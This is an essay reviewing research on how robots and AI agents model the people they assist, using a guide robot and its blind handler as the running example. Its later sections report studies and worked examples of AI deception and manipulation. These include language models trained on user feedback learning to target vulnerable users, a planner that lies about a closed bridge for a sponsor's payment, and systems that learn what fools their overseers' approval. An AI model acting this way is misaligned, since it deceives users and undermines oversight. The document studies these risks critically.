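Real intents are often harder to convey, even between people with relevant training. Armies teach officers to write a statement of "commander's intent", which gives the purpose of an operation so that subordinates can adapt if the plan fails. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a US Army report on what robots could learn from this practice, describes a field experiment by Shattuck. Battalion commanders wrote orders that included their intent, and their company commanders then learned that the situation had changed. In some cases the companies could no longer carry out the mission as written, and in others they had finished it early.

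The battalion commanders judged that the company commanders' responses matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases, and six of those matches were poor. How long the officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some officers disagreed about what words like "delay" meant.

In another study in Holder's review, statements that set out priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost, led to better shared understanding than statements that prescribed particular actions. Telling a guide robot "I need to get there before it shuts" would be more useful than telling it "left", because the goal would still apply if the street on the left were closed.

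Language models may have good priors about what people want, but those aren't enough. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's phone tasks, a model could understand why two people want to share a pair of earbuds and still fail because it never opened the sound settings. Success requires both inferring intent and investigating the situation, so the best model's success rate of just under half doesn't show which ability it lacks.

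Laidlaw and colleagues think training is part of the problem, because a model gains little by asking a question or hedging when people rate one response at a time. They propose training language models in an assistance game instead, where a second model would play a user with a hidden task and a third would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. This would reward the assistant for finding out what the user wanted. But their own results suggest a risk. The assistant would learn from a simulated user, and in Minecraft, unrealistic simulated people produced the worst assistants.

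### Intents that aren't settled yet

All these methods assume there is a definite intent to find. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people's preferences are often incomplete. Suppose the handler has a free afternoon and can't choose between the river and the café. If she liked them equally, the offer of a free coffee should settle it. If she is just as torn after the offer, she hasn't ranked them at all. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

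People also form preferences as they act. The handler may say "left" just to get moving, and decide on the café when she smells the coffee. In the 2016 definition of an assistance game, θ is fixed and the person knows it from the start, but the handler doesn't yet know it when she says "left".

One reply is to make θ more complicated, so that it records that she will want the café if she smells coffee and the river if she doesn't. This works if she had that disposition all along, but it seems forced if she really makes up her mind at the café door. Designers could instead let her goals change during the game, but then the robot might get more reward by steering her towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

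A better reply is that a robot doesn't need a complete ranking to be helpful. On Bratman's account, plans are normally partial, so gaps in what someone wants don't show that she has no intent. The requirements in Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework can be partial too. They can cover only the handler's wish to be home by five and to stay out of the road. Her values may also be more settled than her preferences. If the robot knows that she likes quiet places, it can tell her that the café is crowded today and let her decide.

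The objection is therefore stronger against the idea of one hidden reward function than against inferring intent in general. It hardly matters when a person is on an errand to the pharmacy. On a free afternoon, a robot may give the river and the café a probability of 0.5 each because it can't tell which she has chosen, or because she hasn't chosen. More evidence will help only if she has. Until she decides, the robot would do better to choose a street that keeps both within reach.

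## Whether the model has to be built in

A robot that stays on a street within reach of both the river and the café doesn't need to guess which one its handler will choose. This suggests that robots can sometimes help people without a detailed model of them. Designers have four options:

- *No model.* The robot follows a rule or a learned policy that contains nothing about the person. For example, it gives way whenever she tugs the harness.
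- *A black-box predictor.* The robot uses records of past walks to predict what she will do next, without representing why.
- *A theory-of-mind model.* The robot estimates her beliefs and goals and works out from them what she will do.
- *An implicit model.* Designers build in nothing about her, but training leaves information about her inside the policy, where it affects what the robot does.

An implicit model has to form during training. Designers train a policy without building in a model of the person, then test the policy or look inside it to find out whether one has formed. The world-model theorems describe conditions under which a policy must contain such information, but they don't show which option works best in practice.

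### A lane merge with three kinds of learner

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the first three options in a driving simulator. A robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead. It has to move left, but another driver is coming up behind. If the robot pulls out, the driver will slow down to make room. If it waits for the driver to pass, it loses time.

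The driver was a program that weighed making progress, keeping its distance from other cars, staying in lane and driving smoothly. The theory-of-mind learner assumed that the driver worked this way and only had to learn how much weight the driver gave each consideration. The black-box learner trained a neural network to predict the driver's movements. Both learners used their predictions to plan the robot's route. A third, model-free learner made no predictions and improved its policy by trial and error.

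The theory-of-mind learner could merge in front before it had any data on how the driver reacted to another car, because it assumed that drivers avoid collisions and therefore that this one would brake. The black-box learner needed about ten times as much data to do as well, and succeeded only when the researchers gave it examples produced by the best possible policy for that driver. When it collected its own data, it never improved. It predicted that the driver wouldn't react, so it never pulled out and never got an example of the driver braking. A guide robot that always waited for its handler to step first could get stuck in the same way, because it would never collect data on whether she would follow.

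The model-free learner used several orders of magnitude more data and never caught up. But this is weak evidence that it needed a model of the driver, because it also had no model of how the cars moved and couldn't plan ahead. Swamy and colleagues think these other limitations probably explain much of the gap.

The researchers then changed the driver in eight ways that contradicted the theory-of-mind learner's assumptions. One driver had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and a third aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot. The theory-of-mind learner still did well, and the black-box learner never outperformed it.

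This was partly luck. Several of the changes made the driver slower, which made merging easier. With the aggressive driver, the learner wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down, but this error cancelled out a flaw in the robot's planner, which looked only a few steps ahead. A correct prediction would have made merging look like a bad idea to the planner, even though merging worked out better over the whole drive.

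Errors might have compounded in another task, which is one reason Swamy and colleagues decline to say which kind of model is best. In an earlier version of their experiment, the robot came up behind a driver to get them to move aside, and almost any prediction led to the right plan. They also expect black-box predictors to perform best eventually, given enough of the right data. The study's "theory of mind" model gave the driver goals but assumed that the driver already knew the robot's plan, so it could not represent a false belief about what the robot would do. The study therefore supports building in the assumption that people pursue goals, but it doesn't test whether a robot should model their false beliefs.

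### Models that form during training

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for implicit models in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soups. They trained a recurrent network, which uses a set of numbers called a hidden state as memory. They rewarded it for the team's cooking and gave it no built-in mechanism for modelling its partner.

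The partners were programs that differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The slowest waited nine steps between actions. At every step, the agent could choose which job its partner did, but it had to work out from experience which one the partner was good at. In the tests, it met partners with combinations of speeds it had not seen in training.

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others that each lacked one ingredient. One had no memory, one had trained with only one partner, and one couldn't direct what its partner did. Across five kitchens, the full agent outperformed the agent without memory and the agent trained with one partner. It was also better at giving partners the work they were faster at.

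The researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict a partner's speed from the agent's hidden states. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than chance. Their accuracy rose as the game went on and was highest for the full agent. It was much lower for the agent that couldn't direct its partner, lower even than for the agent that had trained with only one partner.

This fits the claim in the paper's title, since knowing a partner's strengths is most useful to an agent that can act on that knowledge. When the researchers made the agent itself faster, it learned a policy that didn't depend on its partner at all. A guide robot strong enough to pull its handler along might similarly learn little about her.

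However, a successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information. The agent trained with one partner didn't need to learn to tell partners apart, yet probes could partly recover their speeds from its hidden state. A slow partner presumably leaves different traces in the agent's memory, for example because a pot stays empty for longer. Information in memory that doesn't affect behaviour isn't a model in the sense used here.

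A second experiment gives better evidence. Halfway through a game, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the agent's partner with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent moved its new partner to the other job. An agent could hardly do this without tracking something about its partner's abilities.

In a third experiment, the agent could sense only its own position and direction and what it was holding. Its partners ranged from competent to almost random. It averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. These scores suggest that it adapted to partners it couldn't see, but they are less direct evidence of a model than the probes and the switch of partners.

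All of this concerns simple facts about programs, such as how fast they work. It doesn't show that the same training would produce a representation of what a person believes or wants.

### Training with and without human data

Two earlier Overcooked studies tested agents with real people and seem to disagree about whether designers need data on human behaviour. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that the data helped. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half to train a network to imitate human players. They then trained one agent to play with this imitator and others to play with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

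Agents trained only with other agents picked up rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, and would wait beside it while their human partner filled the other. When 60 people each played with one type of agent, the agent trained with the imitator scored significantly higher than the others.

The imitator was needed only during training, and the finished agent was just a policy. Designers can therefore use a model of people to train a system without building one into it. This can also be safer than giving the system an explicit model to plan with. A planner that Carroll and colleagues tested did well with an exact model of its partner but got stuck in loops with an imperfect one.

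Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent to work with people without using any recordings of them. They first trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to work with all these saved versions, which differed in habits and skill. In games with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than one trained with a model that imitated people, and the participants preferred it.

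Variety in the partners' skill mattered a great deal. Without the half-trained and untrained partners, the agent's average with a simulated human fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7. But the comparison with human data was not very demanding. The imitator had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

The two studies may have less to do with modelling people than they seem to. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (*OvercookedV2*, 2025) found that agents failed with new partners in the original game largely because they met situations they had never seen in training. When the researchers added more of these situations to training, the problem shrank. They concluded that the game was not a suitable test of coordination. The human imitator may have helped mainly by leading agents into unfamiliar situations. Carroll and colleagues considered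 this explanation but thought it unlikely.

Training without human data may also leave an agent with a more basic problem, which is that it can't work well with people whose goals differ from those of its training partners. All the partners in Strouse and colleagues' pool had learned to maximise the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes such an agent working with someone who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The agent keeps adding onions, and the pair produce worthless soup. Similarly, a guide robot trained with simulated handlers who all want the fastest route may learn to adapt to different walking speeds, but not to a woman who prefers quiet streets. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward function and isn't designed to infer what people want.

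*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) extended these methods by varying the kitchens as well as the partners during training. Its agent outperformed earlier ones in kitchens it hadn't seen, including in games with real people.

The largest recent gains came from language models that write policies as computer programs. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each model the rules of a game and asked for a program that would work well with unfamiliar partners. The model could test its program against a copy of itself and revise it. In one kitchen from Gessler and colleagues' harder version of Overcooked, partners have to settle on a convention while they play. When paired, programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate runs scored an average of 218 in that kitchen, while the best earlier method scored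 23.

Nobody told the models what strategy to use, but some of the programs they wrote included code that modelled how a partner would respond. Language models learn from human writing, though, so human data still played a part. The partners in this test were programs written by the same model, and may have been easier to predict than people.

### Helping without inferring goals

Other researchers have tried to do without a model of what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that a machine should instead increase a person's ability to affect the world through her actions, which researchers call empowerment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure it as

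*I*(*a*<sup>H</sup>; *s*<sup>+</sup> | *s*),

the mutual information between the person's action *a*<sup>H</sup> and a future state *s*<sup>+</sup>, given the present state *s*. This is the amount that her action reveals about where things will end up.

Suppose the handler is equally likely to say "left" or "right" at a corner. If the robot always obeys, her command determines which street she will be on a minute later, and the mutual information between the command and the street is one bit. If the robot goes right whatever she says, it is zero. If the robot obeys nine times out of ten and otherwise goes the other way, it is about 0.53 bits. A robot that maximises this quantity will follow her commands and move obstacles out of her way without guessing where she is going.

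Myers and colleagues prove that, for a machine that looks far enough ahead, more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that people usually choose well, that they can eventually reach every state, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is false for someone who goes to the same pharmacy every week, and a robot that knew her habits could do better by using them.

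Mutual information also doesn't measure whether an outcome is the one she meant. A robot that always turned right when she said "left", and left when she said "right", would score a full bit. Someone who had learned this could still get where she wanted, but a new handler would go the wrong way. And a robot designed to keep her options open may not help her when she wants to give some up. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices about where to go on holiday.

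They tested their method in Overcooked with simulated people. In one kitchen it scored 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the person's reward function. But an assistant that moved at random scored 69 there, so the method beat a very poor version of goal inference.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code. They trained it to write what the programmer would predictably have typed next and to stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. Fourteen of 18 programmers said they preferred it to an untrained version whose suggestions had a fixed maximum length. The programmers accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's.

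This result is promising, but the method still involves some modelling of people. It uses a language model as a black-box predictor of what the programmer will type. Myers and colleagues' assistant also has to observe the person's actions and learn which future states tend to follow from them. Both methods replace a model of the person's goals with a model of their behaviour.

They also model only the user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports that assistants trained to empower one simulated person reduced a bystander's control over events in 27% to 96% of randomly generated environments, depending on the conditions. A guide robot might keep its handler's options open by standing in a doorway that other people need to use.

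### Theory of mind in language models

Language models can already answer questions about what people believe, which might seem to make the choice between these methods unnecessary. In a survey for the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Hieu Minh Nguyen reports that GPT-4 performed about as well as children aged seven to ten on some tests of theory of mind, and as well as adults on some standard tests of false belief and irony. Some models outperformed people on sixth-order questions, which involve six nested levels of belief.

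But simple changes to the tests could make models fail, and most models did much worse than people on harder tests designed for models. If the box in the Sally-Anne test were made of glass, for example, Sally would see the marble when she came back and would look in the box. A model that had only learned how the familiar story ends would still answer "basket". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes new tests that researchers have designed to get a more robust picture. Newer models have replaced the ones in Nguyen's survey, so these failures may no longer occur.

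Nguyen also describes evidence that probes can read a story character's beliefs from a model's internal activity, and that changing this activity along the direction the probe found significantly affects the model's answers. This is stronger evidence than the Overcooked probes provide, because it shows that the information influences what the model does.

Even so, a model that can answer questions about beliefs may not use the answers when it acts. *EnactToM* (2026) found that several models scored substantially higher on direct questions about mental states than on tasks that required them to act on the same kind of understanding. People show a similar gap. Adults who know what a partner can see fall back on their own point of view when they have too much else to think about.

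*Observe, Share, or Predict* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explicit predictions help language models work together. One model controlled a robot and another a simulated person, and the two did household jobs such as moving plates to the kitchen. The researchers varied whether each model could see what its partner was doing, whether the two shared what they knew about objects, and whether each had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

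Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for all four models tested. Requiring the models to predict their partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. The predictions were often wrong. Even with complete information about where objects were, the two Llama models wrongly predicted the type of their partner's next action more than half the time.

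Part of the harm may have come from the longer prompt, which also listed the partner's available actions. None of the four models was among the strongest of late 2026, and a better predictor might have helped. But the result is consistent with Carroll and colleagues' finding that a planner did badly with an inaccurate model of its partner. This result also shows that asking a system to reason about its partner isn't a reliable way to improve it.

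Models with higher test scores may still make better partners than models with lower ones. To find out, researchers would need to give many models both kinds of test, preferably with real people as partners. Until they do, a high score on false-belief questions is a poor reason to trust a language model to control a guide robot.

### What an explicit model is needed for

If "need" means that a system can't perform well otherwise, these experiments don't show that anyone needs to build in an explicit model. Agents without one worked well with unfamiliar partners, sometimes better than agents trained with a model of people. They did need memory and varied partners, and probably a task in which the best action depended on who the partner was.

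The case for building in a model is stronger when data is scarce. The agents in Mon-Williams and colleagues' study trained for 15 million steps, which is feasible in a simulated kitchen but not for a robot guiding a blind woman through traffic, because the robot would have to cause thousands of near misses to learn how she reacts to them. It could instead start by assuming that she wants to avoid being hit, just as Swamy and colleagues' learner assumed that drivers avoid collisions. The robot could also train in simulation, but then someone would have to write the simulated handlers' beliefs and goals, which are themselves an explicit model.

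Another reason to build the model in is that engineers can inspect it. Suppose the robot takes its handler to the café when she wanted the pharmacy. With an explicit model, an engineer can check whether the robot misjudged her destination or her belief about which way she was facing, and correct the part that was wrong. If that information is spread across a hidden state, the engineer has to train a probe to find it, which requires labelled examples. Mon-Williams and colleagues had labels because they set their partners' speeds themselves, but nobody has a record of what a real handler believed at every kerb.

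A policy written as a program may offer some of both advantages, since a language model can produce it without a hand-built model of the partner and an engineer can still read it. But a readable model of the person doesn't necessarily guide the system's behaviour. When Szlatincsán and colleagues required predictions, the language models explicitly mentioned their partners in at least 55% of cases, and in some settings every time, but completed fewer tasks. To find out whether a guide robot relies on its estimate of the handler's beliefs, an engineer would have to change the estimate and see whether the robot acts differently.

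## Dangers of modelling people

If a robot acts on its estimate of what its handler believes and wants, a wrong estimate can make it act against her. An accurate estimate can also harm her, because the robot can manipulate her more easily if it has information about where she makes mistakes.

### What behaviour can't reveal

Suppose the handler turns left at a corner, towards the pharmacy. The robot could explain this in two ways:

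- She wants to reach the pharmacy, and she is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid the pharmacy, and she always does the opposite of what would serve her.

The second explanation is absurd, but it fits this turn and every other turn she will ever make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π = *p*(*R*). An observer sees only π. Any reward function at all is compatible with it, because some planner ignores its input and always produces π. And if −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

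(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

Watching her in more places doesn't help, since both explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. The absurd explanation needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. Some useless explanations are even simpler, for example that her only aim at each moment is to do whatever she does. A sensible explanation would have to include her biases in detail, which would make it long, though this is a plausible conjecture and has not been proved.

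The robot therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from behaviour. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is more behaviour and the robot has to assume she means it. But the assumptions can be weak. At a kerb, assuming that adults usually try to avoid being run over is enough to rule out the reversed explanation. The theorem shows that nobody can learn what people want from data alone, but a guide robot's designers don't need to.

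Less absurd explanations can also be impossible to tell apart. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider people who misperceive how well their choices turn out. Suppose one route is clear on 80% of trips and another on 40%, but the handler remembers only half of the clear trips as clear. She will choose exactly like someone with a perfect memory whose routes are clear on 40% and 20% of trips. An observer who sees only her choices can only guess which of these people she is. A guide robot can do better because it walks the routes with her and can count the clear trips itself.

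Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, where someone discounts bad results from an option they already trust. They prove that an observer can detect this bias by making the trusted option fail repeatedly, because only a biased person will keep choosing it. A robot could test someone this way by pretending that her favourite route was blocked, but it would be deceiving her.

### How far a small mistake can spread

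The usual assumption that people err at random is only roughly true. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask the obvious question, which is whether a mostly accurate model of a person leads to a mostly accurate estimate of what they want. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard name for inferring a reward function from behaviour.)

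*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a worrying and a reassuring answer about how errors in a model of a person affect the reward inferred from that person's actions. The paper measures the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model gives the same probabilities as the real person and grows as the two differ. For any set of recorded actions in a task with continuous actions, the authors can construct a person who differs from the model by as little as they like, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. However, this person deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the recording.

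The reassuring answer is a bound on the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × E[KL(real person ‖ model)].

Here θ\* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred one, and *c* is a positive constant. Halving the model's error halves the bound. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. Hong and colleagues admit that even a simple navigation problem can violate the condition.

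The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose there are four actions, rewards are at most 1, and the robot assumes that someone values each step at 99% of the one before when the true figure is 98%. Hong and colleagues' formula then guarantees only that the divergence is at most 400.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. They recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed early. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved the assumed model from an expert player towards this imitation. But the reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and a handler's wishes are harder to summarise.

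*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which mistakes a robot can safely make about how a person acts when it infers what she wants from her behaviour. If the robot assumes she makes random errors, it can be wrong about how often she errs and still rank every policy correctly. It will still find the best policy for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If it assumes she never errs, these guarantees don't hold. Nearly every standard model fails if the robot misjudges how heavily she discounts the future or how she thinks her actions change the world.

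Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error of this last kind can be serious. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies alike. With such an error, they can't guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance they describe as very large.

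Suppose someone gains 900 points on entering a bakery and loses 1,000 on leaving a minute later. If she discounts the future by 10% a minute, the loss counts as 900 when she enters, so it cancels the gain. At 11%, the loss counts as 890, so the visit is worth 10 points to her. A robot that assumes 10% can add this gain and loss to its estimate of her reward without changing how well the estimate fits her behaviour. If her real rate is 11%, the addition makes the estimate wrong, and larger gains and losses would increase the error.

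Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. Both criticisms seem right. But Skalse and Abate's result depends on allowing rewards like the bakery's, with huge gains and losses that almost cancel, and people rarely have such rewards. A robot that considers only a list of destinations, each with a single reward on arrival, excludes them, but her real destination might not be on the list.

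A more recent theorem, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also limits the damage. If a reward close to the person's real one explains everything she does, what the robot learns will carry over to new environments about as well as her own behaviour would. The theorem covers someone who is slightly mistaken about her objective, but it doesn't help designers find out whether the person their robot learns from is only slightly mistaken.

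The robot can also be wrong about her options or her experience. If it wrongly thinks she knows about a footbridge, it may conclude from her detour that she dislikes bridges. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that errors like this can, in the worst case, teach a robot the opposite of what someone wants, though some kinds do much less harm. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Yet false assumptions about drivers did no harm in Swamy and colleagues' lane merge, so the damage depends on the task.

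A handler who has just moved house is still learning which routes she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that if the robot knows only that her choices improve over time, it can learn which option is best for her but not how much better it is. This is enough to pick the best route, but not to choose between the others when that route is closed.

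Designers can also try to correct for bias without a full theory of it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a method for training language models on people's ratings. A second language model estimates how likely each rating is to be biased, and suspect ratings count for less in training. This improved the learned reward even though the bias detection was imperfect. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, since a machine decides when to discount what people say.

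### The pilots Boeing assumed

The designers of Boeing's 737 MAX misjudged how people would react. Its automatic system, MCAS, could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS responded to false readings and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, but it could activate again five seconds later, according to testimony from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

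Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise the problem and immediately take the right action. *Aerospace America*, the magazine of an engineering society, reported that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all the possible alerts together.

In the real emergencies, the crews faced several alerts at once. NTSB investigators were concerned that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions (*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, 2019). Official guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. The NTSB called for better ways of checking these assumptions.

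MCAS itself contained no model of a pilot, but Boeing's safety assessment did, and it wrongly described someone dealing with one problem in a quiet cockpit. The case therefore doesn't show that machines are safer without models of people. Any design that relies on a person to catch a failure depends on predicting what that person will do, and Boeing failed to test its prediction under realistic conditions. A guide robot's makers would make the same mistake if they tested how handlers respond to a sudden stop only in an empty car park.

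### The case for systems that don't model people

Better testing reduces errors, but it doesn't protect people from a system that understands them well and uses that understanding against them. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urged safety researchers to put more effort into advanced AI that doesn't model people at all.

Their main argument is that people check a system's work by whether it looks good to them, and this is weaker evidence if the system knows what looks good to them. Suppose half the routes a guide robot might propose are safe. Its handler approves 90% of the safe ones and, because she can often hear traffic, only 20% of the unsafe ones. A route she approves then has an 82% probability of being safe. Now suppose the robot has learned which sounds worry her, and the unsafe routes it proposes are quiet ones. If she approves 90% of those too, her approval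 is no longer evidence of safety, and the probability drops back to 50%.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. They concede that engineers who keep adjusting any system until it passes their checks also tend to select for whatever fools them. But they expect this pressure to be weaker than when the system itself optimises against a model of its judges.

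They also argue that modelling people is very close to manipulating them. A robot that can predict how its handler will react to each thing it might say needs only a different objective to start choosing its words for their effect on the handler. Programming errors become more dangerous for the same reason. A mistake that reversed the sign of a puzzle-solving program's objective would make it fail at puzzles, whereas the same mistake in a robot's estimate of what its handler fears would make the robot seek those things out.

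### What the proposal would cost

Critics reply that a system without models of people would be much less useful. People want very few of the things a powerful system could do, and identifying them takes a great deal of information about people. A general rule such as "change as little as possible" provides only a small part of that information. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that this is a serious difficulty. They also accept that tasks contain some information about human purposes, because a transit system has to suit its passengers and even a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it.

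Avoiding human models would also weaken oversight. Supervisors often want to judge a system's reasoning as well as its answers, but their comments on that reasoning give the system information about them. Withholding these comments would prevent that, but supervisors would then have to judge the system by its results alone. Unless all developers agreed to give up human models, those who did would probably fall behind the rest.

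The leading AI systems have since learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which Kumar and Garrabrant had identified as more likely to produce models of people than training in artificial environments. Their proposal is therefore largely outdated as a plan for the most capable general systems, but it still makes sense for narrow ones, such as the part of a guide robot that detects approaching cars.

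Their argument about checking has, if anything, become more important. If a system has a model of what people approve of, its developers need checks that don't depend on approval. For example, a program that checks mathematical proofs accepts only steps that follow, however persuasive the prose around them. Engineers testing a guide robot could use a separate sensor to record how close each car came to the handler, and compare this with her ratings of the trip.

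### From expected plans to deceptive ones

Explicable planning makes a robot's behaviour fit what a person expects, and very small changes to it can produce deception. Suppose the bridge on the way to the pharmacy is open and takes 5 minutes, the underpass takes 9, and the handler knows both times. A café in the underpass pays the robot's operator for each passer-by, and the operator has made this payment worth 8 minutes in the robot's objective. As before, *w* is the weight the robot puts on the handler's surprise, and speaking takes one minute.

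| Option | Robot's cost | Gap in her model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Take the underpass silently | 9 − 8 = 1 | 4 | 1 + 4*w* |
| Say the bridge is closed, then take the underpass | 1 + 9 − 8 = 2 | 0 | 2 |

The lie always beats the honest route, and it beats silence when *w* is above 0.25. Putting more weight on her expectations therefore makes lying more attractive. Model reconciliation's rule against false corrections would forbid this lie, but a designer could remove that rule without changing the rest of the planner. The rule also allows the robot to mislead her with true statements. For example, it could mention that the underpass is sheltered and leave out the café.

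A robot built to hide its goal can reverse legible motion in the same way, by picking the movement that makes the goal seem least likely to the observer. With the friend watching across the square, it would walk straight ahead instead of swinging wide.

### Systems that exploit people's weaknesses

A system can learn to manipulate people without being designed to. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how this could happen with a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences. Suppose the robot can either serve her existing wishes, for a score of 10, or influence her into wanting something easy to provide. Satisfying the new wish would score 100 if it counted as what she really wants, but 5 if her old wishes still counted. If the robot assigns a 10% probability to the new wish being what she really wants, influencing her has an expected score of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. This is more than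 10, so the robot will influence her.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues found something similar in language models in their 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Models trained to earn positive feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Using another model to filter out bad responses during training helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

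This is strong evidence that training on approval can teach a model to look for users' weaknesses. The users were simulated, so it doesn't show how often real people would fall for the same tactics. But a test on a random sample of users could easily miss behaviour aimed at one user in fifty.

Experiments with real people have mostly measured persuasion. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, from 2025, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When the model had basic personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported experiments with nearly 77,000 people the same year. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%, while tailoring messages to the individual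 mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The larger study suggests that general knowledge of people may be enough to influence them, although it looked at political persuasion, which isn't the same as exploiting a weakness. If general knowledge is enough, hiding a handler's personal details from a robot would only partly protect her.

### What a robot has to record

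To predict where its user is going, a guide robot needs a record of where she has been, which could reveal her home address, her medical appointments and the hours when her house is empty. To estimate what she believes about the street, it might also store what she said and which sounds she noticed. She may want to keep these details private. The robot's cameras will also record passers-by who never agreed to be recorded.

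An explicit model of a person at least lets that person see and delete an entry such as "pharmacy, Tuesdays". If the same information is spread through a trained network, the person and the manufacturer may both be unaware of it.

Recording more isn't always useful either. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible people would leave identical records but prefer different actions, any method that relies on the records alone will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however long the records are. A reliable statement from the person can settle which action they prefer. A guide robot could therefore ask its handler where she is going, keep the answer until they arrive, and then delete it. She would have to tell it again on the next trip, but some handlers will prefer that to having the robot keep a record of where they go.

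## Carrying on, changing course or asking

When a guide robot is unsure what its handler wants, or finds that its plan won't work, it often has less drastic options than refusing her command. It can carry on with its best guess, or change the plan and tell her. It can also ask her a question and use the answer to choose, or stop at a corner, describe both streets and let her decide.

Handing the decision back makes most sense when the robot can no longer judge what to do. Mirsky gives the example of a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. But the person has to be ready to take over, and a handler who has followed the robot through unfamiliar streets for ten minutes may know less than the robot about which way to go.

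### When a question is worth asking

The robot should ask if the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the cost of interrupting:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that its best guess is right, *L* is the cost of a mistake and *c* is the cost of the interruption.

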